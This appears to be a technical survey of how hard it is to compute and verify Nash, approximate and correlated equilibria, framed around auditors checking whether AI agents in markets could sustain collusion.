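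Computer scientists call the general problem rational verification. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) start with a set of states, rules for moving between them, and a goal for each agent. They ask whether some Nash equilibrium produces a sequence of states that satisfies a given formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". For the two sellers, "G high" means that both prices stay high forever, and "GF low" means that a low price keeps recurring. An auditor can check that every equilibrium satisfies a formula by checking that no equilibrium satisfies its negation. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool that checks whether some or every equilibrium satisfies a formula and can also construct equilibrium strategies.

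The search for an equilibrium uses threats like the sellers' price war. For one class of goals, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a sequence of states can arise in equilibrium if, whenever an agent that would miss its goal departs from the plan, the others can stop it from ever reaching that goal. An algorithm can therefore first find the states in which the others can do this, then look for a sequence that the threats can sustain.

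The difficulty depends on how the auditor expresses the goals and the claim:

| Agents' goals | Claim to test | Does some equilibrium satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |

Problems in 2EXPTIME can take time on the order of $2^{2^n}$. This hardness does not rest on an unproved assumption, and neither does the hardness of planning from a short description of a market. GR(1) is a restricted form of LTL for claims such as "if these events keep recurring, then so do those". It can still express "low prices eventually stop for good", so an auditor's test for lasting collusion among sellers that maximize average profit falls under the NP-complete case.

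These results assume that every agent sees the whole state. If agents have private information, as they usually do in negotiations, the problem is undecidable in general. The results also assume that the agents' strategies are deterministic programs with finite memory, which excludes language models whose output is partly random.

A correct answer may also be of little use to the auditor. The sellers' threat of a price war sustains collusion in any market where sellers observe each other's prices, care enough about the future and would lose more from the war than they gain by undercutting. Every such market has a collusive equilibrium, so the auditor still has to judge whether the agents are likely to end up in one.

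### Searching for approximate equilibria

An auditor of a one-round game can weaken the question by tolerating small gains from switching. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, showed that this shortens the search in very large games. Suppose two agents have $N$ actions each and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For every Nash equilibrium and every

$$k \ge \frac{12 \ln N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

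there is an ε-equilibrium in which each agent picks evenly from a list of $k$ actions, possibly with repeats, and earns within ε of its payoff in the original equilibrium.

In the proof, each agent's list consists of $k$ actions drawn at random from its equilibrium strategy, and the agent plays each draw equally often. With enough draws, the average payoffs come close to the original ones. The chance that a particular switch looks much too attractive shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, and there are only $2N$ switches. At the stated $k$, there is a positive probability that the payoffs are close enough and no switch looks much too attractive, so at least one suitable pair of lists must exist.

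An auditor can therefore go through every pair of lists and test whether each is an ε-equilibrium. If no ε-equilibrium gives both agents more than $r - \varepsilon$, this certifies that collusion cannot give both agents $r$ or more in any Nash equilibrium. For a fixed ε, the running time is about $N^{\log N}$. This is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial in $N$ but far more slowly than an exponential.

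For games of moderate size, however, the guarantee does not shorten the search in practice. With 100 actions and an ε of 0.1, the required $k$ is about 5,500, far more than the number of actions. There are roughly $10^{430}$ pairs of such lists, whereas trying all $10^{60}$ pairs of supports gives an exact answer. Even an ε of 0.5 requires lists of about 220 actions. With an ε of 0.1, the lists become shorter than the action set only when each agent has more than about 11,000 actions.

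An auditor could still search much shorter lists. If each agent has 100 actions and each list has two entries, there are only about 25 million pairs of lists to check. This search might find a collusive profile, but it could not rule out one that uses longer lists.

With $m$ agents, the required list length rises to $3m^2 \ln(m^2N)/\varepsilon^2$, or about 276,000 for ten agents with 100 actions each and an ε of 0.1. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* proves that some approximate equilibrium needs only a number of actions proportional to $\log m + \log N$. That is enough for an auditor to find one approximate equilibrium, but ruling out collusion requires longer lists because they must match the payoffs of every equilibrium.

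A positive result from the search is also hard to interpret. Suppose the formula in Conitzer and Sandholm's game is unsatisfiable and the agents try the scheme with an arbitrary string. An agent then gains most by switching to a clause that the string fails to satisfy, which raises its payoff from $n-1$ to $n$, or by $1/n$ on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 variables, an auditor who tolerates gains of 0.01 will find a high-paying ε-equilibrium for every formula, even though the only exact equilibrium may be at $f$. That ε-equilibrium might still be worth reporting, since real agents may not notice or pursue such a small gain.

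Some markets have a structure that helps more than tolerance does. Suppose a seller charges $p$, its rival charges $q$, and demand is linear. The seller's profit is

$$p(a - p + cq) = p(a-p) + c\,p\,q,$$

a sum of two terms, each of which multiplies something that depends on $p$ by something that depends on $q$. Mathematicians say that such a payoff table has rank at most 2. Lipton and colleagues prove that if both tables have rank at most $r$, there is an exact equilibrium in which each agent uses at most $r+1$ actions. One can choose these smaller strategies to leave both agents' payoffs as they were in any given equilibrium. An auditor of two sellers with 100 possible prices each therefore only needs to check supports of up to three prices, which makes about 28 billion pairs. That is a large calculation but a feasible one, and it covers the payoffs of every equilibrium.

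### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*, gave evidence that no polynomial method can replace the quasi-polynomial search in games without helpful structure. They proved that a polynomial method for finding an ε-equilibrium with a nearly maximal total payoff, for a small fixed ε, would solve satisfiability in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

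*Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) extended the result to every ε below 1/8 and to other questions, such as whether some ε-equilibrium gives both agents at least a certain payoff. The proof first converts the formula into a slightly longer one. If the original is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least a fixed fraction of the new formula's clauses unsatisfied. This replaces the gain of $1/n$ in Conitzer and Sandholm's game with a difference that stays larger than a fixed ε as $n$ grows.

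They then divide the variables and the clauses into about $\sqrt n$ groups each. One agent assigns values to a group of variables, and the other assigns values to the variables in a group of clauses. Both agents score if the clauses are true and the two assignments agree. Additional actions punish an agent that concentrates on a few easy groups. Each assignment covers about $\sqrt n$ variables, so each agent has roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, and $N^{\log N}$ is roughly $2^n$.

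Both papers then relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Under ETH, finding good ε-equilibria takes about $N^{\log N}$ steps, so Lipton and colleagues' method is close to the best possible.

In October 2026, AI models refuted ETH. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

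$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, and both come with machine-checked proofs. By late November there was also a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

The lower bounds for ε-equilibria therefore no longer follow from the theorems as stated. But as Fortnow points out, a consequence of ETH can be true even though ETH is false. The reductions do not depend on ETH. They show that a fast method for equilibria would give a fast method for 3-SAT, but not the converse, so the new 3-SAT algorithm does not by itself speed up the search for equilibria.

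Braverman and colleagues' result suggests that a weaker assumption would also rule out a polynomial method: that 3-SAT cannot be solved in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps. The new algorithm is much slower than that. For a million variables, the exponent $\sqrt n$ is 1,000, while the new algorithm's exponent, $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, is about 970,000, ignoring constants.

One can also infer what would preserve the full lower bound, although Deligkas and colleagues state it only under ETH. In their construction, $\log N$ equals $\sqrt n$ up to powers of $\log n$, so $n$ equals $(\log N)^2$ up to powers of $\log\log N$. Suppose 3-SAT needs at least $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ steps for some constant $c$. Solving the game then takes at least

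$$2^{(\log N)^2/(\log\log N)^{d}} = N^{\log N/(\log\log N)^{d}}$$

steps for some constant $d$. This has the same form as the original bound, which already allowed for such a factor. The assumption is compatible with the new algorithm, whose exponent is smaller than $n$ by less than a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. If researchers someday solve 3-SAT in $2^{n^{3/4}}$ steps and that proves optimal, the same calculation gives a weaker bound of about $N^{\sqrt{\log N}}$, which is still more than polynomial.

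The refutation does not affect the results for exact equilibria or for rational verification, because none of them assume ETH. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) relies on a separate assumption about PPAD for finding any ε-equilibrium at all.

The new algorithm also does not make an auditor's calculations faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

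Polynomial-time methods exist for much larger tolerances. Deligkas and colleagues cite work by Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński that approximates the payoffs of the best equilibria, to varying degrees, when ε is at least about 0.38. If payoffs run from 0 to 300, that means ignoring gains of up to 115, more than three times what the agent in the first-price auction could gain by lying.

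## Predicting which equilibrium the agents reach

An auditor who cannot rule out every bad equilibrium might instead try to predict the agents' behavior by computing one equilibrium and assuming that they will play it. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one can take too long, and agents that learn from experience may settle at a different equilibrium or at none.

### From the end of a line to a game

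Complexity theorists define PPAD, the class of searches that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, through a problem called End-of-Line. Rubinstein states it with two circuits, $S$ for "successor" and $P$ for "predecessor", each of which turns a string of $m$ bits into another. The all-zeros string $0^m$ has a successor but no predecessor, so a line starts there. The task is to find a string $x$ for which

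$$P(S(x)) \neq x \quad\text{or}\quad S(P(x)) \neq x \neq 0^m.$$

The first condition holds where a line stops, and the second where another line starts. With three bits, the line might run 000 → 110 → 011 → 101 and stop there, so 101 is a solution. As in the maze described earlier, the line must stop somewhere, but with fifty bits it may pass through a quadrillion strings first. A method that only runs the circuits, without examining how they work, needs exponentially many runs in the worst case.

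*PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part II)* (Farina, 2024) outlines how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou turned this problem into a game in two steps. The first step replaces the line with a continuous function $f$ from a cube to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, $f$ leaves at least one point unmoved. The usual construction divides the cube into small cells, routes the line through neighbouring cells, and chooses $f$ so that it moves every point noticeably except near the end of a line. Finding a point that $f$ barely moves therefore solves the original problem.

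The second step replaces $f$ with payoffs. Suppose one agent picks $x$ and the other picks $y$. The first loses more the further $x$ is from $y$, and the second loses more the further $y$ is from $f(x)$. Both agents have zero regret only if $x = y$ and $y = f(x)$, so $x$ must be a point that $f$ maps to itself. For example, if $f(x) = 1 - x/2$, both must choose 2/3.

Agents in a finite game choose from a list of actions, so the construction has to represent $x$ by the probabilities with which they play those actions. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) describes the generalized circuits that Chen, Deng and Teng used to do this for two-player games. The gates of such a circuit do approximate arithmetic and logic on numbers between 0 and 1 and may form loops. If one gate outputs $1 - x$ and another copies that output back to $x$, only $x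 = 1/2$ satisfies both gates exactly. A large circuit of this kind can encode $f$, and the payoffs of a two-player game can encode the circuit.

### How accurate a fast forecast can be

An auditor may be content with an ε-equilibrium. With two agents, $N$ actions each and a fixed ε, the small-support search of Lipton and colleagues finds one in about $N^{\log N}$ steps. Rubinstein proved that for some fixed ε, which the theorem does not specify, any method needs

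$$N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$$

steps, where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. The proof assumes ETH for PPAD, the conjecture that End-of-Line takes about $2^n$ steps when the two circuits have total size $n$. Like the proofs based on the original ETH, it produces a game with roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions per agent.

Polynomial-time methods exist for larger values of ε, including a simple one that guarantees an ε of 1/2 when payoffs are between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be any action of the first agent, $b$ the second agent's best response to $a$, and $c$ the first agent's best response to $b$. The first agent plays $a$ and $c$ with probability 1/2 each, and the second always plays $b$. The first agent's regret is at most 1/2, because it plays its best response half the time and can lose at most 1 the rest of the time. The second agent's regret is also at most 1/2, because $b$ is its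 best response to $a$, which the first agent plays half the time.

Later methods reduced the guarantee to 0.382, 0.364, 0.3393 and, fifteen years later, 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced it to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. For symmetric games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives a slightly better guarantee of $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.293.

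The guarantees get worse as the number of agents grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a guarantee of 1/2 for three agents and a general method that turns a guarantee of α for $r$ agents into $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $r+1$. Applying that method repeatedly gives the rest of this table, which leaves out an arbitrarily small extra error.

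| Agents | ε guaranteed in polynomial time | Same gain if payoffs run from 0 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.310 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 150 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 225 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 267 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a method may do much better on a particular game. But a profile in which an agent could gain 93 out of 300 by switching is a poor forecast, since an agent that noticed this would probably switch.

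Deng and colleagues prove that no fixed ε below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of agents, again assuming ETH for PPAD. Their proof starts from a hard two-player game and builds a larger game in which every agent submits a sequence of proposed action pairs. In each round a filter penalizes proposals that do badly against the mixture of everyone's surviving proposals, and an agent earns 1 only if the filter penalizes none of its proposals. The filter always removes a fixed share of the total weight, so the average payoff is low. But if the surviving proposals do not yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game, any agent could earn almost 1 by submitting better ones. So if no agent can gain that much by changing its proposals, the surviving proposals must yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

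The result holds even if the forecast may be wrong about a fixed fraction of the agents. Suppose an auditor accepts any profile in which at least half the agents would gain no more than 0.9 by switching. Finding such a profile is easy with up to twenty agents, because one can fix arbitrary actions for half of them and apply a known method to the remaining ten or fewer. But with enough agents, even this weak forecast takes more than polynomial time in some games. Deng and colleagues leave open exactly how many agents are enough. Even symmetric games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 can be this hard.

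Greater precision also requires much more computation. For two agents, the small-support search takes about $N^{(\log N)/\varepsilon^2}$ steps, so halving ε quadruples the exponent. Golowich (2026) proved in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that no method can do substantially better when ε shrinks as $N$ grows, provided ε stays well above $1/\sqrt{N}$. Earlier techniques had not ruled out an exponent of $(\log N)/\varepsilon$, which would only double when ε is halved.

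### The assumptions behind these bounds

Golowich's theorem relies on two conjectures, ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) proposed the second, which states that for some fixed positive ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to assign values to a generalized circuit so that all but a fraction δ of its gates are accurate to within ε. If this conjecture is true, it can be hard to find a strategy profile in which almost every agent has little to gain by switching, even in games where each agent has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

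OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, in a strong form where the circuit is only slightly larger than the End-of-Line problem it encodes. The size matters because a reduction that greatly enlarged the problem would weaken any lower bound carried over from it. With this proof, Golowich's result depends only on ETH for PPAD. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show a limit on how many gates may fail, since a polynomial-time method exists for every fixed ε if δ is above 1/5.

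The refutation of the original ETH does not refute ETH for PPAD. A solution to End-of-Line is easy to check, so the search can be written as a satisfiability formula whose length is proportional to $n$. The new 3-SAT algorithm therefore also solves End-of-Line, with the same small saving in the exponent. But as Deng and colleagues point out, ETH for PPAD already allows savings of this size, because its exponent is $n$ only up to powers of $\log n$. An algorithm that took $2^{n^{0.9}}$ steps would refute it.

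For games with many agents, Rubinstein proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It applies when an auditor can learn about a game only by choosing an action for every agent and observing the payoffs, as in a simulator. For some fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium among $n$ agents can then take a number of trials that grows exponentially with $n$.

### Agents that learn

These lower bounds also limit what agents can do. If simple learning rules led quickly to an equilibrium in every game, an auditor could find one quickly by simulating the agents, which would contradict the bounds. So in some games, efficient agents must take a very long time to reach an equilibrium or never reach one.

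Another obstacle is that each agent usually knows only its own payoffs. Suppose an agent has falsified one of two records and an inspector has time to check only one. If the inspector checks the other record, the agent gains 1 from falsifying record A or 3 from falsifying record B, and the inspector loses the same amount. In equilibrium the inspector checks A a quarter of the time, because the agent then expects 3/4 from either record. This probability depends on the agent's possible gains, so an inspector that did not know them would have to learn the probability from the agent's behaviour.

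Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that this lack of information can prevent convergence. They considered uncoupled learning rules, in which an agent responds to everyone's current strategies but knows only its own payoffs. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) sets out the argument for a family of three-player games in which another player's payoffs determine each agent's equilibrium strategy. Changing those payoffs moves the agent's equilibrium strategy without changing its own payoffs, so its learning rule must leave its strategy unchanged at each of the resulting equilibria. Near an equilibrium, the rule therefore has no tendency to correct a small error in the agent's own strategy. Play settles only if small errors shrink in every direction, which means their growth rates must all be negative. This is impossible because the growth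 rates add up to the sum of the agents' self-corrections, which is zero.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules without memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that uncoupled agents that randomize and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium (one in which no agent randomizes) whenever the game has one. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) cites algorithms that reach the profile with the highest total payoff even though each agent sees only its own past actions and payoffs. Such results help an auditor only if the agents run those algorithms. Agents that learn only from payoffs are in effect running Rubinstein's trials, so in some games they need exponentially many rounds to reach even an approximate equilibrium.

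A theorem in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026) identifies an obstacle that would remain even if the agents knew everything and had unlimited computing power. The paper studies agents that adjust continuous strategies, such as prices or the settings of a bidding program. It focuses on local equilibria, where no agent gains, to a first approximation, from a small change to its strategy. In one of the paper's games, two agents with directly opposed interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are quadratic. The local equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments plus one separate point.

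They prove that no continuous, deterministic learning rule can keep every one of these equilibria fixed and also draw all starting points steadily towards the set. Similarly, a rubber disc cannot be pulled entirely onto its rim without tearing if the rim stays in place, and a continuous learning rule cannot tear the space of strategies. So under any such rule, either some starting points never lead to the equilibria, or play that starts very close to them can move well away before returning. The theorem applies to standard gradient methods, including those with momentum or changing step sizes. It also holds for all sufficiently similar payoffs, so it does not depend on exact payoff values.

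The theorem does not cover randomized rules, rules that jump, or rules that settle at one chosen equilibrium instead of keeping them all fixed. Language-model agents usually pick their words partly at random, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. It is useful to an auditor mainly as a warning against assuming that learning agents will converge just because equilibria exist.

Even when agents converge, the result can depend on where they start. In the stag hunt, a hunter prefers the stag if it expects the other to hunt the stag more than one time in eight. Two hunters that learn from each other's past choices may end up with payoffs of 8 each or 1 each, depending on their first few hunts. An auditor who computes one equilibrium learns nothing about which one the agents are more likely to reach. Simulating the actual agents from many starting points is usually more informative, although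 it covers only the versions, starting points and number of rounds the auditor tests.

### Are deployed games like the hard ones?

Small changes to the payoffs do not make the hard games easy, which matters in practice because nobody has built a market to encode an End-of-Line problem. Suppose someone changes every payoff by at most σ. Each profile's expected payoff then changes by at most σ, and each agent's regret by at most 2σ, so any equilibrium of the altered game is a 2σ-equilibrium of the original. A fast method for all the altered games would therefore find approximate equilibria of the hard ones, which Rubinstein's theorem rules out when 2σ is at most the ε in that theorem. The same holds for random noise if End-of-Line is also hard for randomized methods. Larger changes might still make the games easy.

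In *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*, Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues show that PPAD is hard if two problems from cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. Those beliefs concern randomly generated instances of the problems, which suggests that hard games could also be generated at random. In principle, someone could use such a method to make a market unpredictable.

None of this shows that hard games are common among real deployments, and it seems reasonable to doubt that they are in a market with a few sellers and a short list of prices. An auditor also risks little by trying to solve a particular game. With a payoff table, the auditor can quickly check any equilibrium a solver returns, and if the solver fails, the auditor knows it has no answer.

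### Games that are easy to solve

Some games have a structure that makes an equilibrium easy to compute. Suppose agents interact in pairs, each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those pairs, and all the payoffs together always add up to zero. Two-player zero-sum games are the simplest case. Since the actual payoffs cancel, the agents' total regret under a profile $x$ is

$$\sum_i \max_a u_i(a, x_{-i}).$$

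Each $u_i(a, x_{-i})$ is linear in the other agents' probabilities, so a linear program can minimize this sum efficiently. The minimum is zero because an equilibrium exists, and any profile that makes the sum zero is an equilibrium. The game between the inspector and the agent fits this description. At equilibrium, the agent falsifies record A three times in four and expects to gain 3/4.

Two agents dividing a fixed sum also fit this class, as does a network of agents that settle bets with one another. Ordinary trade does not fit, because both sides expect to benefit, and neither do sellers that could all profit from higher prices. The agents in a two-player zero-sum game can never gain jointly, so the class excludes exactly the games where an auditor would worry about collusion. Equilibria can also be hard to compute when the agents' interests are opposed. Soleymani and colleagues cite a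 proof that finding even approximate local equilibria is PPAD-hard in such games when the agents choose continuous settings and the payoffs are quadratic. They also cite work showing that common learning rules can cycle in zero-sum games, so an equilibrium that is easy to compute may still be a poor forecast of what the agents do from round to round.

Equilibria are also easier to find in anonymous games, where many agents choose among a few options and each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many others choose each option. Agents that send jobs to one of three cloud providers might fit, if they care only about how busy each provider is. With a thousand agents, each has about 1.5 million payoffs to list, instead of more than $10^{477}$. For $n$ agents, polynomial-time methods find an ε-equilibrium with ε = $n^{-a}$ for any fixed $a$ below 1. With $a = 1/2$ and a thousand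 agents, ε is about 0.03.

*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) shows that polynomial methods can go little further than this. Under ETH for PPAD, an error of $1/n$ takes more than polynomial time even with three options. The agents may have different payoffs, so one can respond sharply when a provider gets its 500th job while another does not care. The cloud example also no longer fits if one customer sends far more jobs than the rest, because it then matters who chose a provider as well as how many did.

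Sellers with many possible prices do not fit, because the number of payoffs to list grows rapidly with the number of prices. Negotiations over several terms fit even less well, because the agents have private information, can send many different messages and can gain from agreement.

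## Weaker equilibrium concepts that can be computed

In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomize independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. Those products are a large part of why Nash equilibria are hard to find. If the agents can instead coordinate through a shared signal, the equilibrium conditions become linear, and a computer with the payoff table can solve them efficiently. An auditor can then make claims about a larger set of outcomes that includes every Nash equilibrium.

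### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Imagine a mediator that draws a profile from a known distribution μ and privately tells each agent its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent $i$ gains by replacing any recommended action $a$ with another action $b$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a, a_{-i})\big] \le 0.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent has to decide whether to deviate before it sees its recommendation. The only requirement is that it cannot gain by switching to one fixed action $b$ throughout:

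$$\sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\big[u_i(b, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\big] \le 0.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

Suppose two sellers each charge a high or a low price. The table shows their profits, with the probability of each outcome in brackets.

| | Seller 2 high | Seller 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 high | 6, 6 ($p$) | 2, 7 ($q$) |
| Seller 1 low | 7, 2 ($r$) | 0, 0 ($s$) |

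If the mediator recommends the high price to seller 1, obeying earns $6p + 2q$ and switching earns $7p$ (both weighted by probability), so the seller obeys if $2q \ge p$. It obeys a recommendation of the low price if $r \ge 2s$. The conditions for seller 2 are $2r \ge p$ and $q \ge 2s$. To find the most the sellers could earn together, an auditor maximizes $12p + 9q + 9r$ subject to these four conditions, with probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum total profit is 10.5, at $p = 1/2$, $q = r = 1/4$ and $s = 0$.

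A short calculation proves that no correlated equilibrium earns the sellers more than 10.5 in total. Both $2q - p$ and $2r - p$ are at least zero, so adding three-quarters of each to the total profit cannot lower it. The result is $10.5(p + q + r)$, which is at most 10.5. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the same bound applies to Nash equilibria. The optimal value of a linear program always has a short proof of this kind, but nobody knows a general way to give one directly for Nash equilibria.

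The bound can be loose. This game has three Nash equilibria, with total profits of 9, 9 and about 9.33, but an auditor could not use the bound to rule out a total of 10.

With only two actions each, the coarse conditions are the same four inequalities. A game with more actions shows how much weaker the coarse concept can be. Suppose each seller picks a whole-number price from 1 to 4, costs are zero, and a single customer buys from the cheaper seller or picks at random if the prices are equal. The mediator recommends 4 to both sellers half the time and 2 to both the other half. Each seller earns an average of 2 when both charge 4 and 1 when both charge 2, or 1.5 overall. If the other seller follows the recommendations, a seller who always charges 2 or always charges 3 also earns 1.5, and one who always charges 1 or always charges 4 earns 1. No fixed price earns more than following the recommendations,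 so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a seller told to charge 4 can charge 3 and earn 3 instead of 2. A seller told to charge 3 or 4 in this game can always earn more by charging less, so in every correlated equilibrium both sellers charge 1 or both charge 2. A coarse correlated equilibrium can have an average price of 3.

### Why learning agents reach these equilibria

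Agents can produce either kind of equilibrium without a mediator. Over $T$ rounds of play, the share of rounds in which each action profile occurred defines a distribution μ. An agent's external regret divided by $T$ equals its expected gain under μ from switching to the best fixed action. If no agent's average external regret exceeds ε, μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to ε. Calibrated regret, which most of this literature calls swap regret, has the same relation to correlated equilibrium, because it allows a different replacement for each action.

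The agents' actions can be correlated without communication. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that two learners might both play one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds. Two sellers that alternated in this way between prices of 4 and 2 would have no external regret.

Simple methods keep external regret low against any opponents. A standard method gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its average regret after $T$ rounds with $N$ actions is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$. With 100 actions, about 184,000 rounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to keep swap regret low as well, by running a separate learner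 for each action and combining their outputs.

Agents can have low regret and still never learn a Nash equilibrium, because regret is averaged over the whole record and their behavior can keep changing from round to round. Deployed agents may not have low regret, since a language model that sets prices may not be running a method that guarantees it. An auditor would have to establish from the records that regret is low.

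### Many agents with few actions each

With fifty agents and two actions each, the linear program has $2^{50}$ unknowns, one for each action profile, but only 100 obedience conditions. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a way to exploit the small number of conditions.

The "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm starts from the dual program, which has one unknown for each obedience condition and one condition for each profile. The dual has no solution, because a correlated equilibrium always exists. The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on it anyway, hence the name, repeatedly shrinking the region that could contain a solution. Whenever the method produces a candidate solution, the algorithm finds independent strategies for the agents under which the candidate fails. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, this requires computing only expected payoffs and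 the long-run averages of small Markov chains. After a polynomial number of steps, the method has proved that the dual has no solution. The strategies collected along the way are enough to build a correlated equilibrium, which *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) describes as a mixture of polynomially many independent profiles.

The algorithm requires that each agent's list of actions be short and that expected payoffs be easy to compute when the agents randomize independently. An arbitrary payoff circuit can violate the second condition, but most games that computer scientists study satisfy it. *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) showed that the original method does not always return an exact equilibrium. It gave a corrected version that finds an approximate equilibrium with any chosen error ε > 0,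 in time that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) gave an exact method.

The algorithm finds a single correlated equilibrium, and an auditor cannot control which one. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for many games of this kind. The bound of 10.5 on the two sellers' profits came from optimizing over all correlated equilibria, so an auditor may be unable to compute a similar bound for fifty agents.

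### The limit in high-dimensional games

Many AI agents choose from a very large or infinite set of actions. A bidding program may have $d$ settings, each a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that bids yes or no on fifty items has $2^{50}$ actions. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (October 2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that correlated equilibria can be as hard to find as Nash equilibria in such games. For any exponent $C$, there is a constant $c$ for which it is PPAD-hard to find a correlated equilibrium with error at most $d^{-c}$ that uses at most $d^C$ profiles. This holds even with two agents whose payoffs are quadratic and concave in their own settings.

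The proof reuses the game from the hardness results for Nash equilibria. One agent chooses a point $x$ and tries to match the other's point $y$, while the other tries to match $f(x)$. In a Nash equilibrium, $x$ is a fixed point of $f$. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended $x$ only has to equal the average of the $y$ values recommended with it, and each recommended $y$ only has to equal the average of $f(x)$ over the $x$ values recommended with it. The recommended values of $x$ therefore form what Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set, in which every point is a weighted average of the values of $f$ at points in the set.

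A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If $f(x) = 1 - x$, then $f$ swaps 0 and 1, so these two points form a fixed set, although the only fixed point is 1/2. To get around this, the proof slows the function down:

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha f(x).$$

The slowed function has the same fixed points but moves all other points only a fraction α as far. With α = 0.1, the function in the example becomes $0.8x + 0.1$, and the only fixed set is the single point 1/2. Slowing also ensures that $f$ barely moves the points on any short cycle. Neighboring points on such a cycle are close together, so $f$ moves all of them in nearly the same way. Since the moves around a cycle must cancel, each one has to be small.

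In higher dimensions, a slowed function can still have spread-out fixed sets, because a point may be the average of several images. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore run many copies of $f$ side by side, each slowed by a different amount. A fixed set of the combined function must use the same averaging weights in every copy. As α approaches zero, each point becomes an average of the points themselves. Points linked in this way must coincide, since a point on the outer edge of a set cannot be an average of points further in. The moves can then cancel only if $f$ leaves that point where it is. An entropy argument shows that for a set of $k$ points, a number of copies proportional to $\log k$ is enough for one of them to yield an approximate fixed point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the idea of using several amounts of slowing at once.

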